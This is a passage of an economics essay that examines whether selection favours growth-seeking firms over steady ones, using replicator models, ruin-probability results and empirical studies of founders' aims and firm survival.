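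Successions can have the same effect as entry. Suppose that owners run their firms for 25 years on average, so that about 4% of capital changes hands each year, and that successors' aims are unrelated to their predecessors'. If 5% of successors seek growth, the equation is the same as for 4% entry, and the share again settles near 14%. Unlike entry, a change of aims at succession counts in the within-member term. The less firms' aims persist, the less selection can shift the mix, so a 3-point advantage achieves little if aims don't carry over from one owner to the next.

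### Crowding and niches

Growth-seekers' advantage may shrink as they become more common. In a local building trade, for example, growth-seeking firms may bid for housing estates and hospitals, while small builders repair roofs and add kitchens. If only a few firms want the large contracts, those firms can expand quickly. As more of the trade's capital goes into competing for these contracts, margins fall. Roof repairs are still available, but a large firm may be unable to do them at a profit because it has so many managers to pay.

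To allow for this, replace the constant s with s(x), an advantage that varies with the growth-seekers' share. Both types can coexist at a share x* where s(x*) = 0, since neither then gains on the other. Such a balance is stable if s is positive just below x* and negative just above it, so that any small disturbance corrects itself. At least one stable balance must exist if s changes smoothly and

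s(0) > 0 and s(1) < 0

Each type outgrows the other when it is rare. Suppose the growth-seekers' advantage is s(x) = 0.03 − 0.05x, where x is their share of the population. A few growth-seekers among steady firms have a 3-point advantage, while a few steady firms among growth-seekers have a 2-point advantage. The mix settles at 60% growth-seekers. If a merger boom pushed their share to 70%, they would have a half-point disadvantage and their share would fall back.

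Crowding that only shrinks the growth-seekers' advantage, s, slows their takeover but does not stop it. If s falls from 3 points when they are rare to half a point when they hold nearly everything, their share takes about 430 years to rise from 5% to 95%, instead of 196. For both types to coexist, steady firms must do better than growth-seekers in some line of business.

Taylor and Jonker compared this kind of stability with a test that the biologist John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in 1973. A mix passes the test if any small group that departs from it does worse than the rest of the population. With two types, passing the test and being dynamically stable are equivalent. With three, a mix can be stable and still fail the test. In one of Taylor and Jonker's examples, a deviant group does better than average at first, but some of its members do better than others, so the group's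 own composition changes and the population spirals back to where it began. After a small change in the pay-offs, the population circles indefinitely. An industry with steady firms, firms that expand and firms that specialise in buying up others might never settle either.

Growth-seekers' advantage can also increase with their share of the capital. Large growth-seekers may get cheaper supplies or persuade a government to write rules that favor them. If s(x) = −0.01 + 0.05x, their share shrinks when it is below 20% and grows toward 100% when it is above. Two industries with identical firms could then end up at opposite extremes because growth-seekers started with 15% of the capital in one and 25% in the other.

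Either niches or the entry of new firms can keep the mix steady, and growth rates should show which is responsible. If entry holds the mix at 41%, established growth-seekers still grow 3 points a year faster than established steady firms, whereas the two grow equally fast if niches hold it there. A fall in the number of new firms would restart the shift where entry had stopped it, but not necessarily where niches had.

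### When firms share their luck

So far each type has grown at a fixed rate, but expansion is often a gamble. Suppose steady firms stay the same size, while growth-seekers put all their capital into a venture each period that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. Ventures gain 5% on average, since (1.6 + 0.5)/2 = 1.05. But a firm that wins once and loses once ends up with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its starting capital, a loss of about 10.6% a period.

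If there are very many firms and their luck is independent, firms that win hold about half of the type's capital in each period, and firms that lose hold the other half. The type's total capital therefore grows by about 5% a period. After 20 periods the total is about 2.65 times its starting level, but the typical firm, with ten wins and ten losses, has only 11% of its original capital. Only about a quarter of the firms are larger than when they began. The 2% of firms with at least 15 wins hold about two-thirds of the type's capital.

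If all the growth-seeking firms share the same luck, for example because every venture depends on the same credit boom, the group does only as well as its typical firm. Its capital then shrinks by about 10.6% a period in the long run. Growth-seekers that start with half of all capital would hold about 73% after 20 periods of independent luck, but about 10% after ten good and ten bad periods of shared luck.

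The average gain over one period is 5% in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict which way the mix will shift. Gardner defines fitness as an expected value, which removes luck from a single period but does not determine what happens over many. Under shared luck, the type's *expected* capital also grows by 5% a period, because a few very lucky histories raise the average. But the chance that the type has more capital than it started with is about 25% after 20 periods and 3% after 100.

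Brennan and Lo (2011) prove the general result in *The Origin of Behavior*. In their model, each individual lives for one period, chooses between two actions, and has a number of offspring that depends on the action and on chance. Offspring inherit their parent's type, which is its probability of choosing each action. When everyone who takes the same action has the same luck, each type's long-run growth rate is set by the expected logarithm of its growth factor, which measures compound growth. The type with the highest value comes to dominate exponentially fast. When luck is independent across individuals, the type with the highest ordinary average wins.

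In one of their examples, conditions are good 60% of the time and bad 40% of the time. One action produces three offspring in good conditions and none in bad, and the other does the reverse. An individual who always takes the first action has more offspring on average, but when everyone faces the same conditions, the first bad period wipes out everyone who behaves that way. The type that takes the first action 60% of the time grows fastest. *The Origin of Risk Aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) likewise derives risk aversion from selection under correlated risk, without assuming that anyone thinks about risk.

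Suppose that firms share the same luck, and that a firm stakes only part of its capital on the venture and keeps the rest idle. Its long-run growth is highest, at about 0.4% a period, when it stakes one-sixth of its capital. If it stakes more than a third, it shrinks. Selection under shared risk can therefore favour firms that seek growth cautiously while removing those that try to grow as fast as possible.

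Luck is usually part shared and part private. Brennan and Lo show that, when the two parts add together, the private part averages out and only the shared part lowers long-run growth. Suppose the venture gains 5% on average, but each firm's own luck moves the result by 40 points either way and the economy moves it by another 15. The best and worst results are still a 60% gain and a 50% loss, but the type now grows by about 3.9% a period. At that average gain, the type shrinks only if the shared swing exceeds 32 points either way.

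Private luck averages out only over many separate draws. When a family of organisms in the model grows, each new member makes its own draw, but a firm that has grown tenfold may place one bet ten times larger. In a population of 100 growth-seekers, perhaps two would hold most of the type's capital after 20 periods, so the type's results would depend largely on two draws. If the number of firms is fixed and each keeps staking everything on a single venture, the type's capital eventually shrinks like that of the typical firm, even though every firm's luck is independent. Growth-seekers avoid this only if large firms spread their capital over many unrelated projects or new growth-seeking firms keep appearing. This calculation still overstates growth-seekers' prospects, because it lets a firm that loses half its capital ten times in a row carry on, whereas models with bankruptcy remove it.

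## Does competition favour firms that seek growth?

The replicator equation shows what follows if growth-seekers have an advantage, but not whether they have one. Since the 1950s, economists have debated the similar question of whether competition favours firms that maximise profit. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the debate back to Armen Alchian, who wrote in 1950 that managers' motives make no difference to which firms last: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear". In 1953, Milton Friedman went further, arguing that a business whose behaviour happens to match profit maximisation will prosper and "acquire resources with which to expand", while other businesses will lose resources. He concluded that economists may treat firms as profit-maximisers, whatever their managers have in mind.

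Alchian claimed only that competition rewards the best of the firms that exist, as in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Friedman's argument is about profit rather than the desire to grow. A profitable business acquires the means to expand, but its owner may prefer to spend the money elsewhere, and the eight small firms in the ten-firm example could all be very profitable. His argument applies to growth-seeking only if owners who want growth also earn more than others or leave more of their earnings in the firm.

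*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) shows that competition can select for profit without selecting for growth. In its model, one firm enters an industry in each period, picks its output at random and never changes it. A firm leaves when its total losses exceed its total profits. If each firm is very small compared with the market and entry costs are low, the firms that remain after a long time are almost certainly ones that happened to pick their most profitable output and also had the best technology and the most favourable demand. Their output is below the level at which their average cost would be lowest, and firms that picked that larger output do not last. The most profitable size therefore need not be a large one, though the model can't show what would happen to a firm that tried to expand, because no firm in it can change its size.

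### Does a firm that stands still go bankrupt?

Some economists have claimed that firms must grow to survive. Marx wrote that competition forces the capitalist "to keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it". But in standard economic theory, a firm can stay the same size for ever if its owner likes. In *Capitalism's Growth Imperative*, Gordon and Rosenthal (2000) used a model of a single firm in a competitive market to try to show that firms can't do this.

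The firm starts with $1,000 of capital and no savings or debts. Each period it earns a random gross profit that averages 25% of its capital. It spends 10% of its capital on replacing worn-out equipment and 15% on overheads and the owner's living. Gordon and Rosenthal call this a no-growth policy because the firm's capital and bank balance would never change if profits were constant. The firm banks the excess in good periods and draws on its savings or borrows in bad ones. Its lenders close it down once its debt reaches half of its capital.

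Since the firm spends exactly what it earns on average, its bank balance behaves like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler with limited funds who never stops playing will eventually lose everything, and Gordon and Rosenthal prove that the firm will eventually go bankrupt too. To find out how soon, they simulated 10,000 identical firms, each with its own random profits. When the profit rate had a standard deviation of 0.4, so that it fell between −15% and 65% in about two periods out of three, more than half the firms were bankrupt by period 10. With a standard deviation of 0.6, 84% were bankrupt by period 50.

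These results seem to doom any owner who keeps her firm small. But the no-growth policy combines two choices, and Gordon and Rosenthal go on to vary them separately:

| | Only replaces worn-out equipment | Invests more than that |
|---|---|---|
| **Spends all it earns on average** | Certain to go bankrupt eventually | Grows faster, but is no more likely to survive |
| **Spends less than it earns on average** | More likely to survive, but hardly grows | More likely to survive, and grows fast |

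Saving improves a firm's chances of survival. A firm that puts every spare dollar into expansion has no more cash in reserve than one whose owner spends the money on holidays, so a run of bad luck is just as dangerous to it. But saving doesn't always protect a firm. When firms both saved and expanded, hardly any failed within 100 periods at a standard deviation of 0.2, but at 0.6 they failed almost as often as under the no-growth policy.

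Firms also cannot all be thrifty at once. One firm's spending is another firm's income, so firms as a group can earn more than they spend only if others, such as households, the government or foreigners, borrow the difference. The advantage of thrift may therefore shrink as thrift spreads, much as crowding can shrink the advantage of expansion.

How soon the firms fail depends heavily on how much profits vary, and the evidence for the figures of 0.4 and 0.6 is thin. Gordon and Rosenthal acknowledge having almost no direct data. They start from the New York Stock Exchange, where the return on all shares together had a standard deviation of 21% a year between 1926 and 1990, and reason that single firms in more competitive markets must vary more. But the return on a share reflects changes in what investors expect the company to earn in all future years, whereas the model requires the variation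 in a single period's profit. Gordon and Rosenthal make a similar point in a footnote about a different puzzle, observing that owning farmland would be far riskier than the variation in grain consumption suggests.

A standard deviation of 0.4 also implies that in one period out of ten, a firm loses more than a quarter of its capital on production, before it pays overheads or replaces equipment. Few bakeries lose that much in a year. With a standard deviation of 0.1, every firm would still go bankrupt eventually, but half would last about 70 periods instead of seven or eight.

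Richters and Siemoneit (2017), in *Fear of stagnation?*, review many supposed "growth imperatives", meaning outside conditions that force a firm, person or state to keep increasing its economic efforts or face ruin. They reject Gordon and Rosenthal's model for a different reason. They object that its owners keep investing and spending at fixed rates while their firms head for bankruptcy, when real owners would cut back.

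Gordon and Rosenthal partly anticipated this criticism. In another version of their model, consumption and investment rise and fall with recent profits, and bankruptcy is no rarer. But matching spending to profits does not make up for past losses. They did not try an owner who spends less than her profits after a bad year until she has rebuilt her savings. Her firm would stay the same size if profits never varied, so her policy fits their definition of no growth, but she would run a smaller risk of bankruptcy. I think the critics are right on this point.

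Richters and Siemoneit agree with the economist Philip Lawn that firms must "profit or die", not "grow or die". After paying to replace worn-out equipment, an owner can withdraw all of each year's profit and still have the same firm next year. They think the pressure to grow comes from technical change. When one firm replaces workers with machines and cheap energy, its costs fall, and its rivals must buy the machines too or lose their customers. They conclude that most firms outside a few niches have to grow. This conclusion seems too quick, because a firm that must invest in new machines need not sell more than before, unless the machines pay for themselves only at a larger output. In that case, technical change would push out owners who insist on staying small.

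Terry-Doyle and Barrett (2025), in *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model*, examined whether a whole economy can stop growing. They simulated separate households, firms and banks that hire, buy, lend and go bankrupt, and compared runs in which workers' productivity rose by an average of 2% a year with runs in which it did not rise. The economy without growth was viable. It had lower unemployment, and wages made up a larger share of income, but large firms held more of the market, crises were more frequent and severe, and firms were more likely to default during them.

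This counts against the idea that competition and interest-bearing debt make general growth a necessity. It doesn't show that a firm can safely choose not to grow, because no firm in the simulation makes that choice. Each firm's productivity changes at random, so some firms grow and others shrink while the average stays level. The extra defaults in crises give a little support to Gordon and Rosenthal, since those defaults suggest that firms are less able to withstand a crisis without general growth.

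### The firm that pays out too much

If thrift matters more than expansion, how much thrift does a firm need? Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, analyse a firm with a cash reserve that rises with its earnings and falls with its losses and with payments to its owners. The firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. In the simplest case, average earnings and payouts are the same every year, and the surplus is the difference between them. As long as the surplus is positive, the chance that the firm will *ever* fail is

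**exp(−2 × surplus × reserve / variance)**

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation of a year's earnings. Suppose that a firm has a reserve of $1 million and earns $60,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $200,000. In millions, the reserve is 1 and the variance is 0.04. If the owner takes out $10,000 a year, the surplus is 0.05 and the chance of ruin is exp(−2.5), or 8%. If she takes out $50,000, the surplus is 0.01 and the chance is 61%. If she takes the full $60,000, the surplus is zero and ruin is certain, as it was under Gordon and Rosenthal's no-growth policy. Doubling the reserve squares the probability, so that 8% becomes 0.7% and 61% becomes 37%.

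A profit-maximiser pays out nothing while its reserve is below a ceiling and pays out everything above that ceiling, rather than choosing a steady payout. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, with later payouts discounted at the rate of interest. A dollar kept in the firm is one the owners don't receive now, but it makes ruin less likely. Each extra dollar adds less safety than the one before, and the ceiling is the level of reserve at which the extra safety is worth exactly a dollar.

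A firm that caps its reserve is certain to fail eventually. Each time the reserve reaches the cap, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it gets back there. This chance may be small, but it never shrinks because the reserve can't grow past the cap, and eventually such a run happens. A firm that always pays out less than it earns may survive indefinitely, because its reserve tends to grow until no likely run of losses could exhaust it.

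Dutta and Radner's equations also give the profit-maximiser's expected life. At an interest rate of 5%, the ceiling for the firm with average earnings of $60,000 is about $775,000. The owner would take $225,000 out of the million at once, and the firm would survive for about 38 years on average. At 2%, future payouts are worth more, so the ceiling rises to about $1.33 million and the expected life to about 270 years. An owner who set the ceiling at $2 million and started with a full reserve could expect the firm to last about 2,200 years. It would still be certain to fail eventually, because lasting forever requires a reserve that grows without limit, but a large reserve is enough for any period that matters to an owner.

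Dutta and Radner also consider what happens as new firms keep arriving. Some of the thrifty ones never fail, so their number keeps growing, while the number of profit-maximisers levels off once they fail as fast as new ones enter. Eventually almost no surviving firm maximises profit, which is the opposite of Friedman's conclusion.

Again, "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose every year, ten owners each use their own money to found a firm like this one. Nine maximise profit at a 5% interest rate, and the tenth takes only $10,000 a year. The number of profit-maximisers levels off at about 345, and the thrifty firms need around 375 years to outnumber them. But the thrifty firms hold more than half of all reserves within 90 years, because their reserves keep growing. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Sundaram with the opposite result, in which firms that aim at survival come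 to dominate by number while the few remaining profit-maximisers hold most of the wealth.

The thrifty owner in this example would struggle to attract investors. At 5% interest, her payouts are worth less than $200,000 today, on a reserve of $1 million, while the profit-maximiser's are worth about $1.42 million. Friedman's argument would still hold if investors financed only profit-maximisers. But Dutta and Radner argue that other firms can also attract investment, because firms differ in how much they can earn and investors have to accept what the last firm they finance can offer. If that is $1.10 of expected payouts for each dollar invested, the firm in our example can satisfy its investors with payouts worth $1.1 million and keep the rest, worth about $325,000, as extra protection. This surplus would disappear only if rivals could copy the best firms instantly and without limit.

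Two other features of real markets help the profit-maximiser. Investors may refinance a firm that has run out of cash, which keeps it alive for as long as refinancing is worth the cost. Outsiders may also take over a firm with a large reserve and pay the money out. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers for later work and expect them to limit hoarding but not necessarily end it, since takeovers are expensive. Leaving them out seems the biggest gap in the model for companies with shares on the stock market, though a family that owns all of its firm can ignore such bids.

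Firms in the model can also choose between safer and riskier projects. A profit-maximiser with almost no reserve picks the project that gives it the best chance of survival, and it moves to riskier and more rewarding ones as its reserve grows. Gordon and Rosenthal describe a model by Gordon and Suresh Sethi in which the owner can still earn a living after bankruptcy. As her money runs out, she instead borrows and invests as much as her lenders allow. Rapid expansion may therefore be a sign of desperation rather than lasting ambition.

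### Patience and reinvestment

In Blume and Easley's *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), competition favours profit-maximisers, which looks like the opposite of Dutta and Radner's result. Each owner in the model buys inputs, sells the output a period later, and divides the revenue between her own consumption and the next round of inputs. She can't borrow or sell shares. If two owners are equally patient and one consistently gets more revenue from each dollar of inputs, the other's share of the capital falls toward zero.

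The two results are compatible because the models make different assumptions and, more importantly, define profit maximisation differently. Blume and Easley's profit-maximiser makes the best use of the money left in the firm, while Dutta and Radner's pays out the amount that is best for investors. Competition can therefore reward good use of money and still punish high payouts. Blume and Easley also assume that nothing happens by chance and that everyone foresees prices correctly, so nobody needs a reserve. In their model, doubling a firm's inputs always doubles its output, whereas Dutta and Radner assume that extra capital earns less and less.

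How much money stays in the firm depends on the owner's patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to well-being next year compared with the same well-being this year. Blume and Easley's examples use logarithmic utility, which means a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a person whether she is rich or poor. An owner with this utility reinvests a fixed fraction of her revenue, equal to her discount factor.

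Patience can therefore make up for inefficiency. Suppose that an efficient owner gets $1.06 of revenue from each dollar of inputs and has a discount factor of 0.95. Her capital grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007 a year. If a less efficient owner gets only $1.04 but has a discount factor of 0.97, his capital grows by a factor of 1.0088 a year and slowly gains on hers. Friedman's argument fails here even without luck or bankruptcy, because the owner of the more profitable firm withdraws a larger share of the profit.

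Expansion can also backfire in this model. Suppose one firm makes mostly bread, another makes mostly butter, and people like to eat the two together. If the bread firm has a good year and reinvests the proceeds, it may bake more bread than people want with the available butter. The price of bread falls sharply, the bread firm makes a loss and shrinks, and the butter firm then expands too far. Blume and Easley show that when two goods are poor enough substitutes for each other, these swings never die down. In one of their simulations, an entrepreneur enters with a technology that would make the whole economy more productive, but she loses everything to two less efficient firms even though she starts with a third of all the capital.

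Yet a firm that is the only maker of some product can't vanish in this model, however badly its owner runs it. As its output shrinks, the product's price rises until the firm is profitable again. This is an extreme case of how a niche can protect steady firms from growth-seekers.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, study, rather than firms, the people who own and trade assets. They first assume complete markets, in which people can buy a separate claim for each possible set of future circumstances, such as a recession next year, that pays out if those circumstances occur. How patient people are and how accurate their beliefs are then determine who continues to consume in the long run and whose consumption dwindles to nothing. Their attitude to risk makes no difference.

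If two people have logarithmic utility and the same beliefs, but discount factors of 0.97 and 0.95, the ratio of the more patient person's consumption to the other's grows by a factor of 0.97/0.95 a year, or about 2.1%. If the more patient person starts by consuming one unit for every nine that the other consumes, their consumption will be equal after ln(9)/ln(0.97/0.95), or about 105 years. The more patient person's share of total consumption follows the same curve as the share of a type with a 2.1-point advantage in the replicator equation.

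Mistaken beliefs are costly in the same way. Each person's consumption also rises or falls with the probability she gave to what actually happened, because she bought more claims on the outcomes she thought likely. Suppose a boom comes in half of all years, but the patient person believes the chance is 60%. Her error lowers her consumption by about 2.0% a year relative to that of someone who knows the odds, which cancels nearly all of her advantage from patience.

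These conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are. Blume and Easley's survey gives an example in which some investors are too optimistic about certain assets and bid up their prices. Investors with accurate beliefs see little reason to save at those prices, so they consume more now and their wealth shrinks. The optimists survive because their mistaken beliefs lead them to keep saving. If overconfident founders put more money into their firms than realistic founders do, the same mechanism could favour the overconfident ones.

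### Would the winners be growth-seekers?

The owners who do well in these models are thrifty, patient or good at using money. Some are also growth-seekers, but they don't have to be. An owner might run the same bakery with the same staff for thirty years and bank part of each year's profit. Her capital would grow, which is one of the things growth-seekers want, but her staff and market share would not. If she stops saving once she has enough to survive a long run of bad years, she was saving as a precaution, not out of a lasting disposition to enlarge her holdings. Under Dutta and Radner's equations, that reserve would probably protect her firm for far longer than her lifetime. An ambitious rival who spends every dollar on new branches has no such protection.

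Patience is closer to growth-seeking. An owner who reinvests nearly all her revenue because she cares about the future is building up capital to consume more later, which counts as growth-seeking as long as it is her lasting policy. But her firm need not grow in Blume and Easley's model, because the return on capital falls as patient owners compete for the same inputs. If the most patient owners have a discount factor of 0.97, the return settles at about $1.03 of revenue per dollar of inputs. At that return, reinvesting 97% of revenue just keeps a firm at its present size. Owners with a discount factor of 0.95 reinvest only 95%, so their firms shrink by about 2% a year.

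An owner who wants only to keep her firm the same size can also survive in that world if she too reinvests 97% of her revenue and lives on the other 3%. If even more patient rivals arrive, with a discount factor of 0.98, she will have to live on 2%. Competition reduces the income she can take while keeping the firm the same size, but it doesn't force her to want a larger one.

However, a firm can survive and still lose share of the capital. As in the 100-firm example, growth-seekers can gain share while failing more often. They can do so even if they are also less profitable.

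As a rough guide, the capital of each type of firm grows at its rate of profit times the fraction of profit it reinvests, minus the rate at which it loses capital through failures. Suppose that steady firms earn 10% a year on their capital, reinvest a fifth of that profit, and lose 1% of their capital through failures. Their capital then grows by 1% a year. If growth-seekers earn only 8% but reinvest three-quarters of it and lose 2% through failures, their capital grows by 4%. But if they take so many risks that they lose 6% a year, their capital doesn't grow at all, and the steady firms' capital grows faster. Economic theory allows either outcome, so the direction of drift depends on how much real growth-seekers earn, reinvest and lose.

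## Do growth aims vary, last and pay off among real firms?

To find out how growth-seekers fare, researchers have to ask owners about their aims before their firms have had time to grow or fail. An owner whose firm has stayed small for ten years may say that she never wanted a large one, even if she once did. Researchers on the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics, an American survey, avoided this problem by screening 31,845 people in 2005 and picking out 1,214 who were setting up a firm that was not yet operating. They interviewed these founders in 2006 and then yearly until 2010.

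### Most founders want a small firm

Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, analysed a survey that asked founders to choose between two statements about the future size of their business. Only 24% chose "I want this new business to be as large as possible". The rest wanted a size they could manage alone or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to have four employees after five years, but one in ten expected 29 or more.

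Founders' aims therefore differ a great deal, which is the first condition for a shift in the mix. The 24% figure is less reliable as a count of growth-seekers, because the question offered only two extremes. A founder who hopes to grow from two employees to fifteen over twenty years could reasonably choose either statement. The answers also date from 2006, and founders' ambitions may have changed since.

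The founders also explained in their own words why they were starting a business, with up to two reasons each. Half gave non-financial reasons, such as being their own boss or setting their own hours. About 41% mentioned a good idea or a new product, and 34% mentioned income. Founders with an idea or a product were eight percentage points more likely to want the largest possible firm than founders with non-financial reasons. Plumbers and shopkeepers seem to face Wasserman's choice between being "rich" and being "king", as founders of venture-backed startups do.

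Growth aims vary partly by trade. Hurst and Pugsley found that 40 of the 294 industries in the official statistics contain two-thirds of all firms with fewer than 20 employees, including house-building, law, dentistry, restaurants and hairdressing. In many of these industries, the work depends on the owner's own skill, and a large firm may be no more efficient than a small one. Ambitious founders may also cluster in booming trades, so a fair test of whether ambition helps firms succeed would compare founders within the same trade, such as ambitious dentists with other dentists.

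### How much does founding settle?

Pugsley, Sedláček and Sterk (2019), in *The Nature of Firm Growth*, used census records of nearly all private employers in the United States from 1979 to 2012. They compared businesses with others founded in the same year and the same narrow industry. The correlation between a business's number of employees in its first year and ten years later was 0.55. After nineteen years it was still 0.44. If businesses differed only because of later luck, and the effects of luck wore off, this correlation would eventually fall to zero. From how the correlations level off, they estimate that differences already present at founding explain more than 90% of the variation in size in the first year and about 40% after twenty years. In the published version, Sterk, Sedláček and Pugsley (2021) again attribute most differences in firms' growth to conditions at founding.

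They measured the number of employees, not founders' aims. A firm may be "born to grow" because its founder is ambitious, or because she has a better product or richer backers. If the model is right, founding aims could explain at most 40% of the differences in firm size twenty years later.

The same model raises a problem for forecasts based on the replicator equation, because each firm moves toward its own long-run size and then levels off, apart from random ups and downs. Suppose growth-seekers start with 20% of the capital and level off at 2.5 times their original size, while steady firms stay the same size. The growth-seekers' share rises to 38% and stops there, even without niches or new firms.

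British evidence also suggests that few firms outgrow the rest year after year. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011), in *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, followed more than 5,000 new firms in England and Wales through their accounts at Barclays Bank. They recorded whether each firm's sales growth was above or below the median in each year. Over four years there are 16 possible sequences, so if coin tosses decided everything, each would account for 6.25% of firms. Among the 2,184 firms that lasted five years, the actual shares ranged from 5.2% to 7.6%, and 7.2% of firms beat the median every time. With that many firms, chance alone could easily move a share by a percentage point. (The working paper gives a much narrower margin of 0.14 points, which appears to be an arithmetical slip.)

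Coad and colleagues found that 7.2% of firms beat the median growth rate four years running, which counts against the idea that a large group of firms grows reliably. If a fifth of firms had a 90% chance of beating the median each year, about 15% of all firms would have done so four years running. But a modest advantage would hardly show in this figure. If a fifth of firms had a 65% chance each year and the rest had a 46% chance, the figure would still be 7.2%.

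### What happens when the owner changes?

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organisations rarely succeed in changing their core, which includes their stated goals, form of authority, basic technology and way of reaching customers. Customers, investors and staff prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from settled routines, which are hard to change. An organisation that changes its core loses the benefit of its experience and becomes almost as likely to fail as a new one. This would keep the within-member term of the Price equation small, because few firms would change their aims and many of those that did would close and drop out of the term.

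The argument fits a bank or a hospital better than a bakery. A bakery can keep its stated goal of selling bread whether it has one shop or fifty, and how hard it tries to grow depends mostly on its owner. The relevant evidence is therefore about people. Some of it comes from *The Effect of Small Business Managers' Growth Motivation on Firm Growth*, for which Delmar and Wiklund (2008) interviewed managers in two samples of small Swedish firms more than once. According to Innovations Report's summary of the study, *Motivation of Small Business Managers Affects Firm Growth*, managers' motivation responded partly to how their firms had done but stayed fairly stable.

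Even an owner with stable aims eventually retires. The Olin Brookings Commission (2024) notes that many owners of small American businesses were born between 1946 and 1964 and are approaching retirement. In the earlier example with a three-point advantage, a change of owner every 25 years is enough to hold growth-seekers' share near 14% if successors' aims have little to do with their predecessors'. How closely those aims resemble each other therefore matters as much as how long one owner keeps hers, and the Swedish interviews don't settle how close the resemblance is. Outside investors can also change a firm's direction. Wasserman found that companies were worth more when founders had given up control, which is consistent with a change of aims, although he measured the companies' value and not what anyone wanted.

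These events enter different terms of the Price equation. The table shows how each event alone would affect the original ten firms, two of which seek growth, if every firm had one unit of capital.

| Event | Growth-seekers' share of capital | Selection term | Within-member term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady owner hands over to an ambitious heir | 20% → 30% | 0 | +10 points |
| A steady owner retires and closes the firm | 20% → 22.2% | +2.2 points | 0 |
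| An investor doubles a steady firm's capital and makes it seek growth | 20% → 36.4% | −1.8 points | +18.2 points |
| A growth-seeking firm buys a steady one, counted as expansion and closure | 20% → 30% | +10 points | 0 |
| The same purchase, if the bought firm counts as continuing with new aims | 20% → 30% | 0 | +10 points |

In the investor's case, which is the least obvious, the selection term is negative because the firm that grew was steady at the start of the period, and the whole effect of its conversion goes into the within-member term. The purchase could go into either term. If growth-seekers expand mainly by buying steady firms, how a researcher records those purchases could determine whether they attribute the trend to selection or to changed aims.

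### Do owners who want growth get it?

Success may make owners more ambitious, so a simple correlation between ambition and growth would not show that ambition helps. Delmar and Wiklund therefore used cross-lagged regression, which tests whether motivation at one date predicts later growth after controlling for earlier motivation and earlier growth. Their results supported the hypothesis that motivation itself influences growth. McKelvie, Brattström and Wennberg (2017), in *How young firms achieve growth*, studied 282 Swedish firms and found that the link between wanting growth and growing ran partly through new products and informal innovation, but not through formal research and development.

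In their review of earlier work, Coad and colleagues report that statistical models seldom explain more than 15% of the variation in firms' growth, and that models that include founders' motivation also leave most of it unexplained. But even if ambition has only a weak influence on growth, it can change the mix of firms, because luck averages out over many firms while a small advantage accumulates.

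Among new firms in British bank data, yearly sales growth has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, so sales often double or halve within a year. If a fifth of these firms were growth-seekers and grew three points a year faster than the rest, their ambition would explain about 0.02% of the variation in one year's growth. A researcher would need around 18,000 firms for that three-point gap to be twice its standard error. With 282 firms, the gap would have to be about 24 points to meet the same standard. Yet a three-point advantage would take growth-seekers from 5% of capital to half of it in a century, if nothing else intervened. Small studies can therefore detect only very large advantages, and failing to find one is weak evidence that growth-seekers won't gain share in the long run.

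### Do growing firms fail more often?

Coad and colleagues interpreted their bank records with the gambler's ruin model, which, like Gordon and Rosenthal's, treats a firm as a gambler with limited funds. The model predicts that growth helps a firm survive by building up a reserve, and the records fit this prediction. Among firms that had lasted five years, 5.6% of those with four years of above-median growth closed in the sixth year, compared with 26.4% of those with four years below the median. The order of the years also mattered. The exit rate was 26.6% after two above-median years followed by two below-median ones, but 9.0% when the order was reversed. The published version, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2013), covers 6,247 start-ups and reports the same general pattern.

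Past growth predicted survival even among firms of similar recent size, which the simplest version of the model can't explain. One explanation is that owners often close firms by choice. An owner whose sales have fallen to £50,000 may give up, while another whose sales have risen to £50,000 carries on. If so, ambition could shorten a firm's life, because an owner who hoped for a chain of shops may abandon a single shop that a more contented owner would keep. Consistent with this, Hurst and Pugsley found that firms whose founders wanted independence or flexible hours survived about as often as firms whose founders had a new idea or product, and in some comparisons slightly more often.

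Firms can also grow too fast. In *Too fast to live?*, Coad, Frankish and Storey (2019) followed 6,578 new Barclays customers for up to ten years and sorted them into ten equal groups by their sales growth in the second year. About 77% of the firms active at the end of that year survived the next, but only 47% of the tenth with the lowest growth did. Survival was highest in the seventh or eighth group from the bottom and lower among the fastest growers.

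In this simple comparison, the difference between the top groups was small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when Coad and colleagues combined all the years and allowed for owners' age, education and experience. Faster growth went with better survival in all but the fastest-growing quarter of firms, where it went with worse survival and more loan defaults, so the exits were not just successful owners selling up. Possible reasons for the worse survival include customers who pay months after the firm has paid its suppliers, hurried hiring, and a taste for risk that produces both rapid growth and sudden failure.

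The danger of very fast growth seems to come early. When they measured growth over three years instead of one, very fast growth was no longer associated with worse survival. They suggest this is because a firm must survive three years to have a three-year growth rate, so firms that grow very fast and then fail within three years are left out of the comparison.

Zhou and van der Zwan, in *Is there a risk of growing fast?*, examined 5.8 million yearly observations of Dutch firms between 2003 and 2012. About 6.9% of firms closed in a typical year. Firms whose staff had grown by up to 20% a year were the least likely to close, and firms that shrank were the most likely. Firms that stood still or grew faster fell in between. Very rapid growth was harmful only for some groups of firms, depending on age, size and industry. In Japan, Coad and Kato (2020), in *Growth paths and routes to exit*, likewise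 found that sales growth generally made exit less likely.

Coad, Frankish and Storey cite a 2013 study by Delmar, McKelvie and Wennberg in which growth reduced survival on average. They question the result because the study compares firms with the same return on assets. If growth improves a firm's returns, and better returns help it survive, then holding returns constant hides part of the benefit of growth. They compare this to testing whether beer affects driving by comparing only people with equal blood alcohol. The objection seems right if we want to know the whole effect of growth. The selection term needs no adjustment for returns, since it depends only on how many firms of each kind survive and how large they become.

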